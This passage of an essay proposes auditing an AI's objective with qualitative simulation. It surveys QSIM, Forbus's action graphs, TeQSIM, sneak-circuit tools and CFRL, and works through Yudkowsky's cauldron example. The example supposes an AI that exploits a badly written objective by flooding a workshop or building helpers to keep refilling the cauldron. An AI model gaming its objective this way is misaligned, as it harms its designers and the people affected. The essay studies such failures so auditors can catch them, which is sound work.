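At first the program could not finish the other two cases. Each had six changing quantities, and the program could not determine which of 63 possible combinations would reach their limits first. It then simplified the model by merging its chains of rising and falling functions until one relation remained, in which the net flow of heat falls as the gas gets hotter. Since the net flow is zero at Tₑ, gas that is warming must be below Tₑ and gas that is cooling must be above it, so both cases end at Tₑ.

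Kuipers calls this equilibrium "previously unsuspected," but he suspected it himself, since he had set the problem of finding it. He also did the last step, showing that the equilibrium is stable, by hand. The example shows that a simulator can derive an important value that its input doesn't mention. It is much weaker evidence that a simulator would surprise the person who wrote the model. The simulator also didn't have to add any parts to the model, since the equilibrium results from two heat flows that were there from the start.

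### Why lists grow so long

The main practical obstacle is the length of the list, which reached 63 combinations even in such a small problem. One cause is that the model may not determine whether a variable rises or falls. For example, the water level in a container with one pipe running in and another running out can rise, pause, fall, pause and rise again, which researchers call "chatter." If the level can go either way after each pause, ten pauses produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different histories, even though the differences between them may not matter. Endless chatter can also keep a tree from closing, and then the coverage guarantee no longer applies.

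Unrelated events are another source. Suppose two kettles are heating in different houses. The first may boil before the second, after it, or at the same moment, so a simulator that models both produces three branches. Counting ties, three kettles can boil in 13 orders, five in 541, and ten in more than 100 million. DeCoste emphasizes that this is a serious problem for ordinary large systems such as cars and power plants, whose many parts have little to do with one another. He mentions a conjecture that the envisionment of a detailed nuclear plant model, even from one starting state, might have more states than the universe has atoms.

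The order of events often doesn't affect the final state. In DeCoste's example, a row of water tanks is connected by pipes, and all the tanks end up at the same level no matter which two neighbors equalize first. A standard simulator still follows every order separately, whatever question the user wants answered.

Missing information about the starting state makes the list longer, because the simulator has to consider every combination of the unknown values. DeCoste adds that once someone can open and close valves, almost any state may lead to almost any other. Knowing the starting state then does little to shorten the list. This is a problem for auditing an AI that acts on its surroundings, because the AI can intervene much as a person operating the valves can.

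### Ways to shorten them

Kuipers describes a remedy for each source of branching. For chatter, the program finds the region in which a variable can move up and down freely and replaces all the histories there with one abstract state, keeping only the ways into and out of the region. For unrelated events, the program divides the model into submodels and simulates each separately, considering their interactions only when necessary to simulate a submodel. Ten kettles then require ten short simulations, and the program doesn't have to order their boiling times.

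In 2001, Kuipers wrote that these two methods had "in principle" eliminated intractable branching, because they remove distinctions that don't matter to the person who built the model. He acknowledged that the list for a complex model could still be quite large. An auditor must also ask whether those distinctions matter to the objective. If an AI earned points each time a reading changed direction, chatter would be the behavior to look for, and merging it into one state would hide how the AI could score.

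Another approach is to simulate only part of the tree. TeQSIM, a version of QSIM by Brajnik and Clancy, accepts temporal-logic statements and follows only the branches that can satisfy them. The user might ask for behaviors in which a reservoir eventually overflows, or specify when someone opens a gate. Shults and Kuipers suggest using it in two stages. First, a guided simulation finds a condition that a plan needs in order to succeed. Then an unguided simulation, with that condition added to the model, provides a guarantee. Brajnik and Clancy demonstrated TeQSIM on a realistic problem in water supply management.

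A guided list covers only behaviors that satisfy the user's statements. If a statement describes the failure the user is looking for, an empty list still proves that the failure cannot happen. If a statement is an assumption, such as "the gate opens within an hour," the proof holds only when the assumption is true.

DeCoste's own method works backward from a goal to find the smallest set of facts that determines whether the goal is possible, impossible or inevitable, without describing every state in full. The program first traces possible paths from the goal back to the starting state. It then works out the conditions under which the system would leave those paths for good or could no longer avoid the goal. In principle, the effort depends more on the question than on the size of the whole system. DeCoste tested the method on small examples involving balls, tanks and kitchens, so these tests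 provide little evidence of how well it would work on a power plant.

Working backward requires someone to name the goal. If an auditor names a known disaster, the program will search only for routes to that disaster and will miss disasters nobody thought of. A high score would be a better goal for an audit, because the program would then search for every way to reach it, including unwelcome ones.

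### The argument over what the field had achieved

Most of these remedies came after a public dispute about whether qualitative simulation worked on anything difficult. In *Prolegomena to Any Future Qualitative Physics*, Sacks and Doyle (1992) charged that after fifteen years the field could analyze "only a handful of simple systems." For evidence, they surveyed a collection of 55 papers that represented the state of the art through 1989. They found 37 examples with equations and simplified them by merging rising and falling functions, much as the 1982 program had done.

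Thirty of the 37 were versions of three equations. Sixteen, including the U-tube, describe a single quantity that returns to equilibrium. Eleven describe a weight on a spring or something equivalent, and three describe a pair of linked tanks. Five more involve no change over time, and the other two are more complicated. By Sacks and Doyle's count, the field's methods fully analyzed 24 of the 37, but none of the springs. They added that mathematicians had fully understood all these equations before artificial intelligence existed.

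They also objected that the models were too general. An engineer who lacks an exact equation will assume a plausible one, compare its predictions with observations and revise it. A qualitative simulator has to include every behavior its vague equations permit, however wild, so its output rarely shows which behavior is normal. This is a serious drawback when predicting how a bridge will sway, but it matters less in an audit, whose purpose is to find behavior that a designer would dismiss as abnormal.

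The journal *Computational Intelligence* published the critique together with several replies. *Narrow views, old talks, new beginnings* (Williams, Shirley and colleagues, 1992) set out to clarify the field's goals and describe its major research efforts. *On Shooting Flies with Cannon Balls and Elephants with Rubber Bands* (Joskowicz, 1992) was another reply. *The Physics of Futures Past* (Forbus, 1991) has the longest list of counterexamples. Forbus complained that the survey had left out examples whose papers didn't print equations, although conference papers seldom have room for the details of a large model. The omissions he named included steam propulsion plants, refrigerators and hundreds of electronic circuits.

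Forbus also argued that counting equations was the wrong measure, because most of the programs started from a physical description and had to work out the equations themselves. He defended ambiguous predictions as well. Early in design, before anyone has chosen exact sizes, engineers can use a list of possible behaviors to find the dangerous ones while they are still easy to prevent. He pointed to practical results, such as a furnace controller for composite parts that used qualitative changes in the material to decide when to raise the heat. It cooked the parts faster than the usual statistical methods and spoiled fewer of them.

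These examples rebut the criticism that the field had modeled only toy systems, but they are weaker evidence that full lists are practical for large systems. Forbus explains that in most analyses of plants and refrigerators only the steady running state matters, so the program needs to consider just a handful of states. The furnace controller recognized changes as they happened and didn't have to list everything the furnace could do. An audit would need the full list, which these applications avoided producing.

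In an afterword, Sacks and Doyle regretted some of their wording and said they had meant to encourage work on the field's problems, not discourage it. They called current performance one of the least informative guides to future prospects. They still held that the existing programs failed on simple systems that engineers understand completely, and that using established mathematics directly would bring faster progress.

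De Jong came to a similar view of the method's limits. The research-report version of his 2004 review, *Qualitative Simulation and Related Approaches for the Analysis of Dynamical Systems*, states that spurious behaviors and the explosion in the number of predictions "seriously compromised" the use of QSIM and similar methods on realistic problems in science and engineering. The review recommends combining qualitative simulation with rough numerical bounds and with the geometric methods mathematicians use to study long-term behavior.

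## Adding actions and an objective to the list

The envisionments described so far show physical processes, such as water flowing between tanks or a kettle heating up. They include no agent and don't rank outcomes. To audit an objective, a simulator also needs to include the actions the AI could take in each state and how the objective scores the results.

### Actions as transitions

Forbus (1988), in *Introducing Actions into Qualitative Simulation*, supplied the actions. He started from the fact that every envisionment takes some things for granted. A model of a pot on a lit stove assumes that the stove stays on and the pot stays put, and a cook can change both. Forbus calls facts like these manipulable assumptions. His program computes an envisionment for each consistent combination of them and pools the states. If P_f is the set of assumptions that no action can change, and E(p ∪ P_f)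 is the ordinary envisionment under one combination p of the others, then

States = the union of E(p ∪ P_f) over every consistent p.

Physics still produces the transitions within each envisionment, and actions add transitions from one envisionment to another. Switching off the stove, for example, leads from a state in which the water is heating to one in which it is not. Forbus calls the whole graph an action-augmented envisionment.

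The program describes an action by the facts it removes and the facts it adds. To work out what else changes, the program collects the states in which the new facts hold, gives priority to those that involve no sudden jump in any quantity, and keeps the ones that share the most assumptions with the state before the action. Moving a pot therefore doesn't also turn on the faucet. Usually one state remains, but sometimes several do. For example, if a relief valve opens on a boiler whose pressure is rising, steam escapes while the fire makes more, so the pressure may fall, hold steady or keep rising. The program adds a transition for each possibility.

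Forbus simplified by assuming that the agent does one thing at a time and that its actions never coincide with a change that physics brings about. The agent therefore cannot act in a state that lasts only an instant.

He tested the program on a kitchen with a table, a faucet, a stove and a movable pot. The goal was to have boiling water in the pot. Without actions, the model had 25 states. The agent's actions added twelve two-way choices and one three-way choice, which could have raised the total to 307,200. Most combinations were impossible, and the finished graph had 244 states. Of its 1,054 transitions, 78 came from physics and the rest from actions. Searching the graph produced a sensible ten-step plan that began with putting the pot under the faucet and ended with switching off the stove and returning the pot to the counter.

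The graph is useful for an audit because, in Forbus's words, it "compactly represents the result of executing all possible plans." Within the limits of the model, it shows the AI's whole policy set Π_M. Forbus reported finding no unexpected oddities in a careful examination of the kitchen graph, but there was little room for any because the agent could only move a pot and flip switches.

Forbus suggested using such graphs for safety analyses of power plants, where the physics is complicated but operators can do little except flip switches and turn valves. He considered robots the worst case, because each possible location of each object is a separate choice. An AI with broad abilities is much closer to the robot than to the plant operator.

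### Plans and goals

Brajnik and Clancy (1997) later combined simulation with explicit goals in *Control of Hybrid Systems using Qualitative Simulation*. They used TeQSIM to check plans for a dam with a single floodgate, with data from Lake Travis in Texas. A forecast predicts a sudden increase in inflow from the river. Three goals, written in temporal logic, require that the lake never reach its top, that it never sink to the base of the gate, and that the flow downstream never exceed a fixed limit.

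The first plan simulated was to do nothing. It led to three behaviors, two of which violated the goal of keeping the water below the top. A person then proposed opening the gate once, at some time before the overflow. To find the latest time that would work, the program simulated only behaviors that end in an overflow. In all of these with an opening of at least 3 feet, the gate opened later than 11.2 days, so opening it earlier prevents the overflow. The limit on the downstream flow excluded openings of 6 feet or more. The finished plan was to open the gate by 3, 4 or 5 feet within 11.2 days.

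TeQSIM could check a proposed plan automatically, but Brajnik and Clancy had not yet implemented plan generation. An audit needs plan generation because its purpose is to find plans that nobody would propose. A graph like Forbus's could supply them.

A program that does generate solutions can surprise the people who wrote the problem. *Constraint-Based Qualitative Simulation*, by Apt and Brand, describes a program that searches for a sequence of qualitative states between a given start and end. Its states record spatial relations such as "inside," "meet" and "overlap" instead of whether quantities are rising or falling. In one problem, movers must take a piano from the study to the living room and a table from the living room to the study. Neither the rooms nor the corridor can hold both objects at once, and the objects must never touch.

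Some of the program's first solutions moved the piano through the walls. Apt and Brand had specified how the rooms and the corridor were arranged, but not that an object partly in one space must also be partly in an adjoining one. Once they added this and a few similar facts, the shortest solution took 12 steps and put the table partway into the bedroom while the piano went past.

In this small but real case, a search exposed a solution that the people who wrote the goal had not foreseen. Real pianos don't pass through walls, so the fault was in the model, and the discovery helped to correct the model rather than the goal. A search would have exposed an unintended solution that an AI could actually carry out in the same way.

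### A cauldron with a leak and a tap

In the story Yudkowsky uses, the designers want an AI to put about 4 buckets of water in a cauldron, but the AI floods the workshop. Suppose the cauldron also leaks and the AI controls a tap above it. The audit procedure for this example combines existing parts: Forbus's actions, Kuipers's constraints, and a rule for comparing scores.

Write w for the water in the cauldron and s for the water on the floor. The landmarks for w are 0, MARK and RIM, in that order, and MARK is the 4 buckets that the designers want. The model has these parts:

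- The inflow is constant while the tap is open and zero while it is closed.
- The leak gets stronger as w rises and is zero when the cauldron is empty. It runs into a drain, so it never wets the floor.
- w changes at the rate inflow minus leak.
- When w is at MARK, the open tap supplies more than the leak removes.
- If w is at RIM and still rising, a transition rule switches to a model in which w stays at RIM and the surplus runs onto the floor.

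The cauldron starts empty. If the AI opens the tap and leaves it open, the water rises past MARK and then settles between MARK and the rim, settles exactly at the rim, or overflows. If we did not know that the water rises past MARK, the list would have five outcomes instead of three, because the water could also settle below MARK or exactly at it.

The tap's position is the only manipulable assumption. The full graph therefore consists of one envisionment for an open tap and one for a closed tap, linked by the actions of opening and closing it. The AI can switch between them any number of times, so the graph has infinitely many paths even though it has few states. To keep the scoring simple, we assume that the designers read the score when the AI reports that it has finished. Then only the amounts at that moment matter, and ranking states is enough for two of the objectives below.

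The designers expect the AI to close the tap when the water reaches MARK. Under Forbus's simplification it can't do exactly this, since rising water is at MARK for only an instant. The nearest available plan is to close the tap just after the water passes MARK and report at once, before the leak lowers the level. This plan is π₁ in the first section's scheme.

Whether an open tap causes a flood depends on the cauldron and the strength of the tap, which the AI doesn't control. Forbus compares planning in such a graph to a game in which the agent controls the actions and Nature controls the physics. Nature has no goals, but he notes that Murphy's Law amounts to assuming that Nature plays to win. That assumption is sensible for an auditor, who needs to know if a flood could happen in even one of the cauldrons the model describes.

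### Ranking the behaviors

Let b₁ be the intended behavior and b any other behavior on the list. The model fits many cauldrons, so neither has a single score. What the auditor can ask about is the difference

U(b) − U(b₁),

calculated for every set of exact numbers that fits the model and makes b possible. Both terms must use the same numbers. Otherwise the comparison might set a huge cauldron filled to MARK against a tiny one that overflows. There are four possible verdicts:

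- **Above:** the difference is always positive.
- **Tied:** it is always zero.
- **Below:** it is always negative.
- **Undetermined:** its sign depends on the numbers.

The auditor can safely skip only the behaviors that rank below the intended one. A behavior whose ranking is undetermined needs the same attention as one that ranks above the intended behavior, because the AI may prefer it in some real cauldron.

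Here are three objectives the designers might write:

- (a) More water is better, so U = w + s.
- (b) U = 1 if the water reaches MARK, and 0 otherwise.
- (c) All the water counts, but there is a penalty of k for each bucket on the floor, so U = w + s − ks.

Each verdict compares a behavior with closing the tap just after MARK:

| What happens | Water inside | Water on floor | (a) | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
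| The tap stays closed | 0 | 0 | below | below | below |
| The tap stays open, and the water settles below the rim | above MARK | 0 | above | tied | above |
| The tap stays open, and the water settles at the rim | RIM | 0 | above | tied | above |
| The tap stays open, and the water overflows | RIM | more than 0 | above | tied | undetermined |

Under objective (a), leaving the tap open scores highest in every cauldron, because the water keeps rising after a careful AI would have stopped it. If the cauldron can overflow, flooding scores highest of all, and the score keeps growing for as long as the AI delays its report. This is because Yudkowsky's version of the objective counts water in unbroken contact with the inside of the cauldron, which includes water pouring over the side. If the objective counted only the water inside, a flood would score no better than a cauldron that is exactly full.

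Objective (b) caps the score at 1, but the flood also scores 1, so the objective gives the AI no reason to avoid it. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that maximizes its expected score would take extreme measures, such as building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron, to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. The list contains no probabilities, so it can show a tie between two behaviors when a real AI might prefer one of them. For instance, letting the tap run makes an AI with an unreliable gauge more certain that the water has reached MARK. An auditor should therefore treat a tie between the intended behavior and a bad one as a warning.

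A small change to (b) breaks the tie on the list itself. Suppose the AI gets its point only if the water reaches MARK and then stays at or above it. Closing the tap once now fails, because the leak slowly empties the cauldron. Leaving the tap open succeeds in all three outcomes, including the flood. The AI could also succeed by repeatedly closing the tap and reopening it in time, but that takes far more work for the same score. Because this objective depends on the whole history, the program has to check paths and not just states.

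### Trade-offs

Objective (c) is the only one with an undetermined entry, because signs alone don't determine the sum of a positive and a negative quantity. Compared with the intended behavior, a flood puts slightly more water in the cauldron and more on the floor. Both raise the score, while the penalty lowers it. A program given only these directions can't determine whether the increases outweigh the penalty.

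Suppose the cauldron holds 4 buckets, to the nearest bucket, whether it is full to MARK or to the rim, and 100 more buckets have run onto the floor. With k = 0.5, the flood scores 4 + 100 − 50 = 54. With k = 2, it scores 4 + 100 − 200 = −96. Closing the tap in time scores 4 in both cases. The same entry on the list therefore scores far higher than the intended behavior when k = 0.5 and far lower when k = 2.

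A little algebra removes part of the problem. The score can also be written as

U = w + (1 − k)s,

so the water on the floor raises the score if k is less than 1 and lowers it if k is more than 1. When k is below 1, both remaining effects point the same way and the flood certainly ranks above the intended behavior. The program needs no exact value for this, only the order of k and 1, and the designers can supply that because they chose k themselves.

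If k is more than 1, that still doesn't settle whether overflowing scores higher than stopping at 4 buckets, because the fuller cauldron raises the score and the penalty lowers it. A large flood scores lower than stopping, but a small spill can score higher. For example, with k = 2, a rim at 4.1 buckets and a spill of 0.05 buckets, overflowing scores 4.1 + 0.05 − 0.1 = 4.05, slightly more than the 4 for stopping.

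A ranking still holds without exact numbers when every influence on the score has the same direction, but it can fail when influences conflict. This is a problem for audits because designers who worry about side effects add penalties for them, and every penalty creates such a conflict. Signs alone are most conclusive for a crude objective such as (a), where a careful person might have foreseen the flood anyway.

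Resolving conflicts by assuming a winner can give wrong answers. An earlier planner that Forbus discusses kept its rules manageable by treating anything that pushes a quantity in some direction as moving it that way. Forbus points out that, by this rule, one person with a teaspoon could save an ocean liner that is filling with water. Similarly, an auditor who assumed that penalties always outweigh gains would approve objective (c) at k = 0.5, even though it would lead to the workshop flooding.

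### Objectives without an upper limit

Engineers had a similar problem with their optimization programs, and they developed a check that needs no list of behaviors. In *Model Boundedness*, Papalambros and Wilde say that the easiest and most common mistake in modeling an optimization problem is to leave something out. They recommend checking the model systematically before computing anything. Their method, monotonicity analysis, uses facts about which quantities rise or fall together. If the objective always improves as some variable rises, a constraint must limit how far that variable can rise. If no constraint does, the problem has no best solution, and the modeler has probably forgotten something.

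*Activity Analysis* (Williams and Cagan, 1994) works through Wilde's classic 1975 example of a hydraulic cylinder in detail. The designer wants the lightest cylinder that can deliver a required force. The model measures weight as i + 2t, where i is the inside diameter and t is the wall thickness. If p is the fluid pressure, the force is (π/4)i²p and the wall stress is ip/(2t). The constraints are a minimum force, a minimum wall thickness, a maximum pressure and a maximum stress.

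Making the cylinder narrower always makes it lighter. Only the force requirement stops the width i from shrinking, because a narrower cylinder delivers less force at the same pressure. The best design therefore delivers exactly the minimum required force. If the designer forgot to include that requirement, the width would shrink toward zero, which would solve the problem as stated but make the cylinder useless. Knowing only the direction of each effect is enough to detect this flaw.

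In the cauldron example, the check flags objective (a) because the score rises with the water on the floor and nothing in the model limits that water. It also flags objective (c) when k is below 1. But the check tests only whether the score has a limit, so it passes objective (b), whose score never exceeds 1, even though a flood earns the maximum score. It would also pass (a) if the model included a supply tank of 104 buckets, although the AI would still do best by emptying the tank onto the floor. Papalambros and Wilde also caution that the arguments assume a best solution exists, which can be hard to prove.

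Williams and Cagan turned these ideas into a program that further narrows down where the best solution can be. At the best point, every small change that would improve the objective must run into a constraint. The program uses the signs of slopes instead of their exact values and discards any region where the signs show that this condition cannot hold, so it never discards the true optimum.

Two possibilities remain for the cylinder. Either the force and stress are both at their limits, or the force, thickness and pressure all are. The second possibility leaves a single point. An ordinary numerical search of the original problem took 46.3 seconds. After the signs had narrowed the search, it took 8.1 seconds and found that single point, where the cylinder's inside diameter is about 1.13 inches with the numbers Williams and Cagan used.

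This program combines qualitative reasoning with an objective, as an audit would. The answer it finds lies at the edge of what the constraints allow, which is where we would expect problems from edge instantiation. Two differences limit its use for auditing. The cylinder's dimensions stay constant, while an AI's objective scores behavior that unfolds over time. The program also discards every solution except the best, but an auditor needs to see every behavior that beats the intended one.

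### Taking a quantity to its extreme

Another shortcut is to ask what happens when some quantity becomes infinite. *Exaggeration* (Weld, 1988) illustrates this with a heat exchanger, in which hot oil runs through a pipe surrounded by cold water. If the oil flowed infinitely fast, it would spend almost no time in the pipe and lose almost no heat, so it would come out hotter. From this, the program infers that any increase in speed raises the output temperature.

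The program works in three phases:

1. **Transform.** Replace the quantity in question with an infinite value, or with an infinitely small one if the question is about a decrease.
2. **Simulate.** List the behaviors of this exaggerated system.
3. **Scale.** Compare them with the behaviors of the original system, and assume that a smaller change has the same effect to a smaller degree.

The middle phase needs a special version of QSIM, because ordinary landmarks can't express "infinitely close to the starting temperature." Weld's version classifies every length of time as zero, negligible, finite or infinite. Oil moving infinitely fast crosses a pipe of finite length in negligible time, but cooling by a finite amount at a finite rate takes finite time. So the oil must leave the pipe before it cools noticeably.

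An auditor could use exaggeration to look for floods directly. With an infinitely strong tap, the cauldron fills before the leak can remove any noticeable amount, so an overflow is the only outcome if the tap stays open. The auditor could also exaggerate the penalty in objective (c). The flood ranks first when k is infinitely small but not when k is infinite, so the ranking reverses somewhere in between, though exaggeration doesn't show where.

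The last phase can produce a false prediction. Suppose k = 2 and we want to know how the score changes if the AI leaves the tap open for longer. If the run is infinitely long, the cauldron overflows and the penalty grows without limit, so exaggeration predicts that more time lowers the score. That is false for a half-full cauldron, where more time raises the score until the water reaches the rim. Weld acknowledges that the method can give false answers when a system's response changes direction in this way.

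His thesis, *Theories of Comparative Analysis* (1988), compares exaggeration with a more cautious method called differential qualitative analysis, which traces a change through the model step by step. Its explanation for the heat exchanger is that the oil cools at the same rate as before but for less time, so it comes out hotter. The cautious method never gives a wrong answer. Exaggeration sometimes does, but it solves more problems and often gives simpler explanations. In an audit, exaggeration is therefore better for finding suspicious behaviors than for ruling them out.

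### Adding rough numbers

Rough numbers may settle a verdict that signs leave undetermined. They are usually written as intervals, which give the lowest and highest values a quantity could have. Kuipers describes Q2, an extension of QSIM that carries intervals through the equations a behavior implies. Whenever two calculations give intervals for the same quantity, Q2 keeps only the overlap. If there is no overlap, the behavior is impossible and Q2 deletes it. Because Q2 deletes only contradictory behaviors, the coverage guarantee still holds for every system within the intervals.

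Suppose the open tap supplies 4 to 5 buckets an hour and a cauldron full to the rim leaks 2 to 3. The water can settle only at a level where the leak equals the inflow. At or below the rim, the leak is never more than 3 buckets an hour and the inflow is never less than 4, so both settling outcomes disappear from the list and leaving the tap open is certain to cause a flood. If the tap supplied at most 1.9 buckets an hour, the flood would disappear instead, because the water could not still be rising at the rim.

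Intervals also bound how long a change takes. By the Mean Value Theorem, the amount gained equals some rate reached along the way multiplied by the time taken. On the way to MARK, the water rises at between 1 and 5 buckets an hour, so 4 buckets take between 48 minutes and 4 hours. No flood can start in the first 48 minutes. An AI with only a clock could avoid a flood by closing the tap at 48 minutes, but it could not be sure the water had reached MARK, and to be sure of both it would have to watch the water.

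The range is wide because a single pair of rates is used for the whole time the cauldron is filling. Kuipers describes a refinement, Q3, that adds landmarks in between. Say we know that a half-full cauldron leaks at most 1.5 buckets an hour. Then the first 2 buckets accumulate at 2.5 buckets an hour or more, which takes at most 48 minutes. The other 2 take at most 2 hours, so the upper limit falls from 4 hours to 2 hours and 48 minutes. As the intervals and the steps shrink toward zero, the prediction converges on the exact solution.

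The same arithmetic applies to the score. If k is only known to lie between 0.5 and 2, a flood of 100 buckets scores somewhere between −96 and 54, and the comparison with 4 remains undetermined. A narrower interval for k is more useful. Let it lie between 1.5 and 2, and let the water on the floor be between 50 and 100 buckets. How the program writes the objective now makes a difference:

| Form of the objective | Calculation | Range of scores |
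|---|---|---|
| w + s − ks | between 54 and 104, minus between 75 and 200 | −146 to 29 |
| w + (1 − k)s | 4, minus between 25 and 100 | −96 to −21 |

The two forms are algebraically equivalent, and both ranges contain every possible score. The first range is too wide because it lets the two appearances of s take different values, rewarding the AI for 100 buckets on the floor while penalizing it for only 50. Only the second range lies entirely below 4, which shows that flooding does not give the best score. An audit program that used the first form would raise a false alarm, but it would not miss a real danger. Spills of less than 50 buckets would need a separate entry, since a small enough spill can still give the best score.

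Kuipers also mentions order-of-magnitude facts, such as one quantity being negligible compared with another. Such a fact can settle a trade-off without any intervals. If k = 2 and the space between MARK and the rim is negligible compared with the spill, the penalty outweighs the benefit of a fuller cauldron, so the flood ranks below the intended behavior.

Probabilities are harder to use. Designers may know that a leak is usually weak but be unable to give a firm maximum. In 2001, Kuipers listed using probabilities as an open research problem, because a probability distribution seldom rules out a behavior. A program could use one to assign a low probability to a flood, but it could rarely delete the flood from the list.

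## Telling unintended solutions from intended ones

A simulator can rank behaviors by the objective U, but not by V, the designers' own standard. In the cauldron example, the reader supplied V without noticing, because everyone knows that a flooded workshop is bad. A real audit also needs a source for that judgment. If the auditor can write down everything unwanted, the designers could add the same text to the objective and skip the audit. Otherwise, a person has to judge every simulated behavior that might score as well as the intended one.

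The dilemma is a little less strict than it sounds, because a warning can be much cruder than a penalty. Designers who penalize water on the floor have to decide how much to penalize each bucket, and a bad choice still leads to a flood. An auditor can flag every entry with water on the floor without choosing a number. An unnecessary flag takes someone a minute to read but, unlike an unnecessary penalty, doesn't change what the AI does. So a description that is too rough to optimize can still help a reader decide where to look. But it can't flag bad outcomes that nobody described, and finding those is the main reason for an audit.

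### Recognizing a bad outcome and foreseeing it

Perhaps people can recognize a bad outcome on a list even if they could never have thought of it. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* gives some reasons to expect this. People may generate only options they already like, so someone with a stuck jar never thinks of dynamite. They may also stop too early, noticing that happy people smile and concluding that an AI told to produce smiles will make people happy, without asking whether something else would produce more smiles. A ranked list helps with both mistakes because it includes options nobody would like and shows which ones rank above the intended one.

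Arbital also reports that when someone points out a higher-scoring option, designers resist it much more than they would if they had merely overlooked it. It guesses that people defend a policy they like as they would in a political argument, so the alternative feels like an attack. The entry calls this psychologizing, and its evidence is a handful of episodes. Still, it suggests that having someone other than the objective's author read the list would be a simple precaution.

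Readers can't recognize unintended solutions when the entries are too coarse. Suppose the model of the smile-producing AI has only one relevant variable, the number of smiles. Telling jokes, giving people regular doses of heroin and building tiny molecular faces then all appear as "smiles, rising," and a reader can't tell which are bad. A variable for happiness would separate the molecular faces from the jokes, but the modeler would include it only after realizing that there can be smiles without happiness.

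It also fails when there are too many entries. At one minute per state, the 244 states in Forbus's kitchen graph would take about four hours to read. A graph a thousand times larger would take one person about two years of full-time work, and most people would lose concentration before the end.

### Sneak circuits

Electrical engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. NASA's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Guideline for Electro-Mechanical Systems* (1995) describes a search for hidden paths that switch on an unwanted function or block a wanted one while every component works properly. The technique goes back to work at Boeing in the 1960s, according to Gregory's *Sneak Path Analysis* (2017). In a classic case, the emergency switch for an aircraft's cargo doors could also lower the landing gear. Such paths typically arise when current runs backward through a wire the designer expected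 to carry it in only one direction.

A sneak circuit resembles an unintended solution because nothing has failed. The circuit does what its wiring allows, just as an AI with a bad objective does what its score rewards. A 2010 memorandum from ECSS, the European space standards body, extends the idea beyond electric current to unexpected paths for mass, energy, data or logical sequence. The AI case is harder because an AI that optimizes an objective searches for whatever scores well, while a dangerous combination of switches in a car may never occur in use.

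The analysis is expensive by hand. NASA advises engineers to do it only where the potential for a hazard is high.

### Labels for what a circuit should do

In the 1990s, Chris Price and colleagues at the University of Wales, Aberystwyth, automated the search in car electrical systems. Their simulator doesn't need exact voltages or resistances. It represents each component as one or more resistors with zero resistance, infinite resistance or an ordinary load. A closed switch, for example, has zero resistance, and an open one has infinite. The program works out where current flows, checks whether the current changes the state of any component, and repeats until nothing changes. It has to repeat because one current can lead to another, as when current through a relay's coil closes a switch elsewhere, which may start a new current.

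The raw output of a qualitative simulation is hard to use. Price and Pugh (1996), in *Interpreting Simulation with Functional Labels*, report that even a simple circuit with two sets of headlights produced several pages of component states. They addressed this with functional labels, which name the states that matter to the user. For example, the label "main beam" applies when the left and right main headlights are both active. The labels reduce the several pages to a small diagram of which beams are on at each switch setting.

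Labels also make it possible to detect sneak circuits automatically:

1. For each function, an engineer declares the combinations of inputs that should turn it on.
2. The program simulates every combination of switches.
3. It reports any function that is on when it should be off, or off when it should be on.

In the aircraft example, the engineer would declare that the landing gear comes down only when someone operates the landing-gear switch. When the program tries the emergency door switch alone, it finds that the gear comes down and reports a sneak. Nobody has to anticipate that the doors and the gear might interact.

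This partly resolves the dilemma. The engineer writes a short list of what should happen, and the program flags every departure from it. The engineer must still label the landing gear as important, because the program ignores effects on anything unlabeled. Labeling is manageable for a car's external lighting, which needs only about eight labels, but nobody has a comparable list of everything a capable AI might affect.

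### What the car tools found

In *AutoSteve*, Price describes the commercial tool that grew out of this research. Ford adopted it internationally, and an earlier version had already analyzed all the electrical systems of a new car design. Price reports that, on classic documented sneaks, AutoSteve finds every sneak combination and raises no false alarms. He was affiliated with the company that sold the tool, so he had a stake in the result. He doesn't say how many sneaks engineers discovered in new designs or how many sneak reports they had to read. The evidence for sneak detection therefore comes from cases whose answers people already knew.

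The figures are better for a related task, failure analysis, in which the program breaks one component at a time and reports which functions change. Price and Pugh's headlight circuit has 92 possible failures, and more complex circuits have many hundreds. Each failure adds a row to a report that an engineer checks. For a complex system, engineers might need several months to produce the report by hand, while AutoSteve takes less than a day.

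The tools also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, detectability and likelihood, then multiply the three scores so engineers can start with the most serious rows. After a design change, engineers can ask to see only the rows that differ from the previous report. In an audit, a reader could likewise start with entries that rank high on the objective and affect something important. After a revision of the objective, the reader could read only the entries whose ranking had changed.

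Even an expert can mistake a real unintended behavior for a modeling error. When a simulated headlamp circuit lost a ground connection on its left side, eight lamps lit up instead of the expected two, and the engineer first thought the model must be wrong. The engineer knew this kind of system and could see the bad behavior on the screen, but recognized it as real only after looking closely at the direction of the currents, which ran back to shared fuses and switches that had no power. The suspicion was reasonable, since strange results often do come from faulty models, as when Apt and Brand's piano passed through walls. The engineer could settle the matter because the tool showed how the current reached the lamps. An auditor would need the same kind of information about each surprising entry.

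Car circuits are also an unusually easy case. Snooke and Price (1997) explain in *Challenges for Qualitative Electrical Reasoning in Automotive Circuit Simulation* that the method is most effective when a circuit has a single steady state for each combination of inputs. The list then has one entry per combination and no branching histories, although 20 on-off switches still have more than a million combinations.

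Price, Snooke and colleagues (1997), in *Combining functional and structural reasoning for safety analysis of electrical designs*, say that failure analysis of realistic circuits cannot cover every combination. The engineer chooses the ones that seem likely to be interesting, which in practice are normal operating states. A sneak analysis limited in this way could easily miss the cargo-door problem, because pilots rarely use an emergency switch in normal operation. An audit that tested only the situations its designers considered normal would have the same weakness.

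*Qualitative futures* (Price, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, 2006) reports that failure analysis later became a standard module from the design-software company Mentor Graphics. Sneak path analysis had less success. Gregory wrote in 2017 that safety engineers had not widely adopted it, and considered this unfortunate because the method looks explicitly for flaws in the design itself.

### Requiring the intended route

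A functional label describes a result but not how the circuit produced it. If the main beam comes on at the right switch setting because current flowed through the wrong wire, the label still matches and the program reports nothing. This is a serious gap for auditing an objective, because an unintended solution often produces the result that the objective specifies.

In *CFRL*, Vescovi, Iwasaki and colleagues (1993) designed the Causal Functional Representation Language to close this gap. They argue that a device performs its function only if the desired condition comes true and the device helps cause it. For instance, a thermostat has not performed its function if the weather alone kept the room at the right temperature.

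A CFRL description names a device, the context in which it should work, and a goal. The goal contains one or more graphs in which each node is a condition, such as "the sun is shining," and each arrow specifies which of two conditions comes first and whether the first must cause the second. If the designer adds "by function of" a component to an arrow, the causal path must include an effect of that component. A program checks this by tracing causes through the simulated behavior. For example, the rate of change of the battery's charge in one state is a cause of the charge in the next.

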